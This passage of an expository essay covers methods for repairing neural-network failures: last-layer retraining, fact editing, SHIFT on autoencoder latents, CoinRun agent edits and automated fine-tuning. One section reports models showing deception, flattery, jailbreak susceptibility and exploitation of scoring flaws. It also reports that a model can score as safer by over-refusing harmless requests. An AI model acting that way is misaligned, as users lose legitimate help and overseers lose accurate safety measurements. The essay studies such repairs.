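An engineer can also refit the weights on all the features at once, using labelled data to determine which features should count for less. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* for networks that had learned shortcuts. One network was trained on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background alone.

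They replaced only the last layer of the trained network and trained the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. The background doesn't predict the bird in this set, so using it does little to reduce the new layer's training error. Like Wong and colleagues, they added a penalty that tends to reduce the new layer's use of irrelevant features. The method never identifies a faulty unit, and it works the same way whether or not people can read the features.

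The table shows results for Waterbirds and three other tasks. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, such as waterbirds on land. Mean accuracy is the average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Mean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
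| Hair colour in photographs (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| Relations between sentences (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

Accuracy for the worst-off group rose a lot in every task, while mean accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. As in the example, someone has to decide whether the gain for the rarer group is worth the loss in mean accuracy.

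Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers already carry the right information, and they often do. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

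The method was less effective against ImageNet classifiers' tendency to judge objects by texture, where people judge by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, but lowered its ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network trained from scratch on the altered images followed the shape 81.4% of the time. Some of the information needed for a full repair was apparently missing from the original features or too weak to use.

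This kind of repair doesn't require anyone to understand the units, but somebody usually has to know about the shortcut. To balance the birds and backgrounds, a person must first realise that backgrounds matter and label them. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that reduces this requirement. It holds back some training examples and retrains the last layer on them, giving more weight to those the network handles badly. This would suit an unreadable shortcut better, because nobody can sort images by a pattern they can't see. But the held-back examples must still include some on which the shortcut fails.

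### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural assumption that the best place to repair a model is where engineers locate the problem. It used facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. Humans can read these facts, but the result applies to any repair that starts by locating the problem.

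They located facts with a method called causal tracing. When GPT-J reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in one part of the model and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

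If restoring one layer raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. In practice, the researchers restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights in one layer so that the model gave a new, false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better in layers with larger tracing effects.

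Across 652 facts, the tracing effect at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, had a slight negative correlation with edit success (−0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME works at almost any layer. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so choosing a better layer could hardly raise the score. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including making the model forget a fact, which is closer to removing a failure. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in those tests (58.5% on average), but adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points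 more. They got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

Many layers may hold a given fact, in which case an edit to one can override what the others contribute. An engineer may therefore be able to repair a failure without finding exactly the right place to edit. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. It may have covered up the cause instead of removing it, and the original mechanism could still act on inputs that the edit doesn't reach.

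For this reason, a test of a repair should include more than the prompt used to make the edit. Hase and colleagues checked whether each edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit to the model's answer about where Paris is shouldn't change its answer about Marseille. Their conclusion about tracing also held on these measures.

Location can still help guide a repair. Causal tracing had earlier helped show which word in the prompt an edit should target, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word. The study's experiments also compared whole layers, not individual units, and covered only short factual statements. The backdoor results show that choosing particular units can limit side effects. Both sets of results support testing the planned change rather than assuming that the best place to intervene is where the signal is strongest.

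### Repair through further training

Engineers usually repair a language model by writing or selecting examples of better behaviour and training on them, without first locating a unit to change. In 2026 researchers began to automate this work, which gives some idea of how far it can go when nobody has located the cause.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the scores and tried again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

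They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model's score on one test scored zero overall. The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule). These methods also beat the untrained model on a separate test that the agents never saw.

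The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Of these, 56% mainly used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the desired answers. Another 28% mainly used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and 14% mainly trained the model to match its own outputs. None of these techniques requires anyone to find or describe a unit.

But about 24% of the methods also added or removed a direction in the model's activations. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. That direction has a known function, so these methods aren't examples of repairing an unreadable feature either. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their methods with pruning or editing located units, so the results show that ordinary training can repair many failures, but not that it works better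 than a targeted change.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report similar progress in *A3* with another automated agent that repairs models by fine-tuning. It reduced flattery, political bias and vulnerability to one type of jailbreak, and did better than methods that don't adapt to earlier results.

Both approaches need a way to measure the failure, and they can create new problems that the measure doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues expected one such problem, which is that a model can look safer simply by refusing more requests. When they had agents repair ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, they therefore also checked whether the model refused harmless requests. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the check on harmless requests, so without that check the agents would have chosen a much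 less helpful model. The same check was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The example at the start of this section shows how a repaired failure could come back. In its second version, a classifier that uses only r scores 90%, while one that uses both cues can score 95%. Further training on the same images would therefore tend to restore the weight on u and bring back the five false alarms. Deleting u would prevent this only until the network learned to detect the same pattern with another unit. An engineer who can't describe the pattern might not recognise it there, and would have to rerun the original failing images after each round of training to check whether the failure had returned.

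## When does knowing what a feature means improve the repair?

Repairing a model by scoring its units requires examples that distinguish a good repair from a bad one. In the previous section's worked example, the engineer used ten images to decide whether to delete unit u. Without such images, the engineer might have only a description of what u detects to guide the decision. In the closest test of this, researchers removed gender from a profession classifier by reading its latents. The repaired classifier did almost as well as one trained on ideal data. But deleting gendered words from the text works about as well, so it isn't clear that anyone needed to read the latents.

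### A classifier that mistakes gender for profession

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a linear classifier to tell whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels perfectly, and nothing in the data showed that the classifier should ignore it. Retraining the last layer on balanced data would have required examples such as male nurses, which the researchers assumed they didn't have.

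Their method, called SHIFT, starts by finding the latents that most affect the classifier's error m on the training data. The gradient estimate described earlier can miss an effect when m has levelled off. To reduce this problem, they averaged the gradient over ten values between zero and the latent's activation a:

Δm ≈ −a · (average of ∂m/∂a at 0, 0.1a, 0.2a, …, 0.9a)

In the earlier example, m rose one-for-one with a until a reached 1 and then stayed level. If a is 3, the gradient is 1 at four of the ten points and 0 at the other six, so the estimate is −1.2. The true effect is −1, and the estimate from a single gradient was 0.

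This step produced a list of 67 latents. For each one, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of these activated on female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a latent that activated on "RN" and "nurse". As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies so that it could make better use of the remaining information.

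They compared SHIFT with several alternatives on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the answer doesn't depend on gender.

| Classifier | Basis for the change | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
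|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 20 keywords about the two professions | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | People's judgement of the latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | People's judgement, then more training on biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | Effect on gender accuracy in balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
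| 55 latents removed | Effect on gender accuracy in balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | Correct labels for all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

### What the descriptions added

The best comparison between choosing latents by meaning and choosing them by score is SHIFT without retraining versus removing latents by their effect scores. Both methods removed 55 latents and reached the same profession accuracy. SHIFT did 13 points better on the worst group, even though the scores came from labelled data that SHIFT didn't use. One possible reason is that the scores measured only how much each latent contributed to gender accuracy. A latent that helps with both gender and profession could score highly and be removed, while a person might have kept it.

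A better scoring method might remove that advantage. Latents were scored one at a time, and a search over groups of latents that also protected profession accuracy might have done better. Someone who has balanced labels also doesn't need to choose latents, because the classifier trained directly on balanced data did slightly better on the worst group than SHIFT with retraining (91.9% versus 89.0%). Reading the latents was useful mainly as a substitute for those labels.

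Marks and colleagues also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to text with capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it contributed more to recognising gender or profession. Without labelled examples or a description, they had no basis for deciding whether to remove it.

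Scores could still select neurons, but removing 55 of them left accuracy on the worst group at 41.5%. This doesn't show that being readable makes units better to remove, since a model may spread gender over many more neurons than latents, and removing 55 neurons would then remove less of it. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 latents and reconstruction-error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half.

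The latents in this experiment were also unusually easy to read. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers interested in AI safety to rate interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen latents scored 52.8 on average, while the 30 most important latents for the profession task scored 81.5. Important neurons for the same task scored 36.0. Gender and profession both have obvious words associated with them, so a person might be able to judge far fewer latents when a failure has a less familiar cause.

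The people who judged the latents already knew that gender was the problem. SHIFT is supposed to work even if nobody knows in advance which signal to remove, and someone who saw many latents about women might well have identified gender as the problem without being told. But the experiment didn't test this with people unaware of the bias.

Someone who does know about the bias can use simpler methods. The concept bottleneck in the table classified each biography only by how similar its representation was to those of words such as "hospital" and "tenure". It raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7% without anyone reading a latent. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, points out that SHIFT's success depends on latents for individual tokens. Deleting gendered words from the biographies matches SHIFT's performance and needs no autoencoder.

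The word-deletion result doesn't mean that SHIFT failed. Removing the latents could have left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn the shortcut, but gender accuracy fell slightly further, to 52.0%, when the researchers retrained it on biased data. Both methods relied mainly on the description "gender", though, and once somebody had thought of it, editing the text was as effective as editing the model. Reading latents would have a clearer advantage for a bias that can't be reduced to a list of words.

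### Replacing the person with a score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. They train a biased classifier in the same way, along with a separate linear probe for the unwanted signal, such as gender. They then set the n latents that contribute most to this probe to zero and measure the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

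score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with ideal training − accuracy before)

For the profession accuracies in the table, the formula gives SHIFT (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and gives 0.44 for removing 55 neurons. Removing 55 latents chosen by score also gets 0.86, the same as SHIFT. The formula uses overall accuracy and ignores the worst group, so the benchmark wouldn't detect the higher worst-group accuracy that was human judgement's one advantage in the original experiment.

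Karvonen and colleagues decided against having a language model choose the latents by their meaning, because of the cost and the biases it might introduce. They had people and a language model check the latents chosen by score, and found them interpretable and well matched to the intended concept. So when labels for the unwanted concept are available, choosing by score and choosing by meaning would probably select similar latents. The benchmark doesn't test the harder case where nobody has labelled the unwanted concept.

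Automatic removal is much less effective in the benchmark than in the original experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the test on a widely used autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Removing ten latents scored 0.174 on average, and removing 500 scored 0.351. These scores aren't directly comparable with SHIFT's 0.86, because the benchmark edits one layer of a different model and covers eight pairs of categories. In four of the pairs, the categories are types of product and the shortcut is whether a review is positive.

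The scores may be low partly because a concept is often divided among many latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when the number of latents removed was fixed, most types of autoencoder did worse as they got wider, probably because wider autoencoders split general concepts into narrower ones. This splitting would also make SHIFT harder for a person to use. Someone who removes a latent for "she" but overlooks separate ones for women's names and for "née" leaves the classifier with plenty of clues to gender.

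But this test may not be reliable enough to show which autoencoders separate concepts best. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited its tests and recommended against using this one to evaluate autoencoders. When he repeated the test five times on the same autoencoder, the scores for 500 latents varied so much that a difference of less than about 0.09 between two single runs could be noise. For some autoencoders, scores fell as training continued. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders that had recovered the features more accurately tended to score worse when the test removed many latents.

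The best way of scoring latents may also depend on the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at recognising demographic information. They chose latents either by attribution, which estimates each latent's effect on the model's answer, or by correlation with the demographic group. Attribution worked for stereotypes linking race and gender to professions, and the model could still recognise the demographics associated with names. Correlation worked better for bias about education. An engineer would have to try both and check what else each repair changed. Somebody also has to decide that the model should still recognise that a name is usually a woman's but stop using this to guess her job, and they can't make that distinction from effect scores alone.

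### Editing a game agent

Descriptions can also help predict what a change will do. In 2020, researchers tried this on an agent that had learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game where the player avoids enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The agent saw one small image at a time, and for each it chose an action and estimated its chance of finishing the level. The researchers traced this estimate back to a hidden layer, combined the layer's units into a few directions, and labelled each direction by the parts of the game that activated it.

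The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. Because the agent had no memory, it jumped too far, as if the buzzsaw had disappeared. In one image, the agent's estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape for a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the agent mistook its own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. These examples were hand-picked, but they show how labels can help a person explain a change in the estimate and check that explanation against the image.

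To test their labels, the researchers edited the agent's weights so that it would ignore either buzzsaws or enemies moving left. If the labels were right, each edit should mainly increase failures caused by the object the agent was meant to ignore. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of each failure.

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
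|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly had the predicted effects. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, which makes sense because enemies can change direction. An engineer using only effect scores could have found and deleted a direction that mattered, but wouldn't have known to check buzzsaw and enemy failures separately to show that the edit was specific.

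The labels didn't identify everything the agent used to detect buzzsaws. If the first edit had removed all of this ability, failures should have risen to about 32%, as they did when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible. The researchers could achieve only about half of this effect without damaging other abilities, so the agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. An accurate label for one direction doesn't show that no other direction has the same meaning. The researchers also intended these edits to make the agent worse, and removing a harmful behaviour could be harder.

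The same researchers found that agents with more interpretable features tended to perform better on new levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how interpretable each agent's features were without being told how many levels it had trained on. For agents trained on 100 levels, they judged an average of 20% of features interpretable, and the agents completed about 63% of new levels. For agents trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 84% and 99%. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers regarded any general link as unproven.

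If the link is real, an unreadable feature may sometimes be a sign that a model has memorised accidents of its training data. That could give an engineer some reason to distrust a feature before knowing what it detects. That alone wouldn't justify deleting the feature, because in the experiments on relabelled photographs, patterns that people couldn't see helped networks classify new images.

### The cost of a wrong label

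A description can also make a repair worse by giving the engineer a reason to make a change or skip a test. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined latents from Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. As the title indicates, a latent with a sensible label can respond to something unrelated. An engineer who removed the coffee latent to stop a model from discussing coffee might also change how it writes about funerals, and would have no reason to test for that.

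Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's claims that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features and that researchers can use these features to control a model's output. Those claims rested partly on steering, which means setting a latent to an artificially high or low value. In one of Anthropic's examples, raising a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its highest normal activation changed a model's advice for reaching a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

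Researchers reproduced the basic results, but steering was fragile. Its effect depended on the layer, the context and how strongly they steered the latent. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. They concluded that current methods often aren't reliable enough for safety-critical applications, and that the field should focus more on predicting and controlling a model's output than on interpreting its internal representations.

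As with neurons, a label based only on activating text doesn't show what a latent does. Ronge and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben. By that standard, a part of a model represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present and if changing it alters the role the concept plays in the model's answer. The CoinRun edits tested the second condition directly. Huang and colleagues tested neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that a description can score highly on automatic measures and fail both conditions.

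People also mislabel latents. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often labelled a latent by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked its grammatical role, such as marking plural nouns. In SHIFT, this kind of mistake could lead someone to keep a latent labelled "nursing" that mostly responds to "she" in biographies of nurses, and the bias would remain after the repair.

Balanced test data would expose a mislabelled latent, but an engineer with balanced data wouldn't have needed the labels. Descriptions are therefore hardest to check when they are most useful. The engineer can partly solve this by using the description to make new tests. If the classifier no longer uses gender, changing "she" to "he" throughout a biography shouldn't change its answer. This test requires no balanced dataset, but it can catch a mislabelled latent only if the engineer has correctly identified the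 unwanted concept.

### Working with whole representations

Some critics think researchers should stop trying to explain models one feature at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what a large model's terabytes of weights do, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation is bound to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

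They also argue that the field has a poor record. In one of their examples, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at a different collection of text, where it responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In another, researchers took months to find the units behind a single task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and those units worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

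Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or weakens them. A researcher might find the direction that separates honest from dishonest answers and shift the model's activity along it, without explaining any of the units involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that these methods have made models more honest, more resistant to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They also point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than overall patterns.

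The evidence from detection partly supports them, because ordinary probes, which also use a whole layer, usually beat detectors built from latents. The evidence is less favourable when nobody knows what is wrong. In *AuditBench*, pushing a model towards honesty made the auditing agent less successful. A direction found this way can also fail on rare inputs, so an engineer who uses one still has to look for inputs where it fails.

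Marks and colleagues had already raised the more basic objection that methods which find a concept's direction from examples "demand that researchers begin with the answer". To find a direction for honesty, a researcher needs examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and so must know beforehand that honesty is the relevant concept. In the profession experiment, a researcher who suspected gender bias could easily have collected examples and removed a gender direction, but SHIFT is meant to help someone who hasn't yet thought of gender.

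The two approaches may also be closer than they appear in the debate. In a comment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, a reader described an experiment on a small Llama model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Of the 15 latents specific to the fine-tuning, 13 barely affected the model's predictions when removed one at a time. But when the reader grouped latents that tended to activate together, three of the five groups had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single latent, and their meanings were readable. This is an informal report of one small experiment, but it fits the earlier evidence that related latents can be more meaningful as a group.

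### When a description is worth the effort

Reading features is most likely to improve a repair when no labelled examples can show whether the model is using the right reason or the wrong one. In the earlier chest X-ray example, if every scan of a sick patient came from one hospital and every healthy scan from another, even a larger sample from the same hospitals wouldn't show whether the unit detected disease or the scanner. If nobody could collect other scans, a person who recognised the scanner's mark could still remove the unit, whereas effect scores would only show that the unit helped the model classify the existing scans.

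A description is also useful when the engineer must predict how a repaired model will behave on inputs that differ from the test data. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M combines two mechanisms to continue numbered lists. Some latents help it move from any number to the next, while others recognise a particular pattern, such as an earlier "A3", and help it produce "4" after the next "A". These look like one skill if the engineer sees only the outputs. Removing a latent for the narrow pattern might fix every failing example that involved the number 3 but leave the same failure in lists that had reached 7. An engineer who knew what the latent does would have a reason to test other numbers.

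Finally, some repairs depend on whether the model should use a feature at all, which measuring accuracy can't settle. In the profession experiment, balanced data made gender useless for predicting profession. In a representative sample of biographies, gender would probably help a classifier guess who is a nurse, and removing it might lower accuracy. An employer could still have good reasons not to let a model use it. Marks and colleagues say the problem with such signals is that people didn't intend the model to use them, however well they predict the label. Nobody can judge that without some idea of what the feature represents. An engineer can measure how much an unreadable feature helps, and for which groups of people, but may still be unable to say whether the model should use it.
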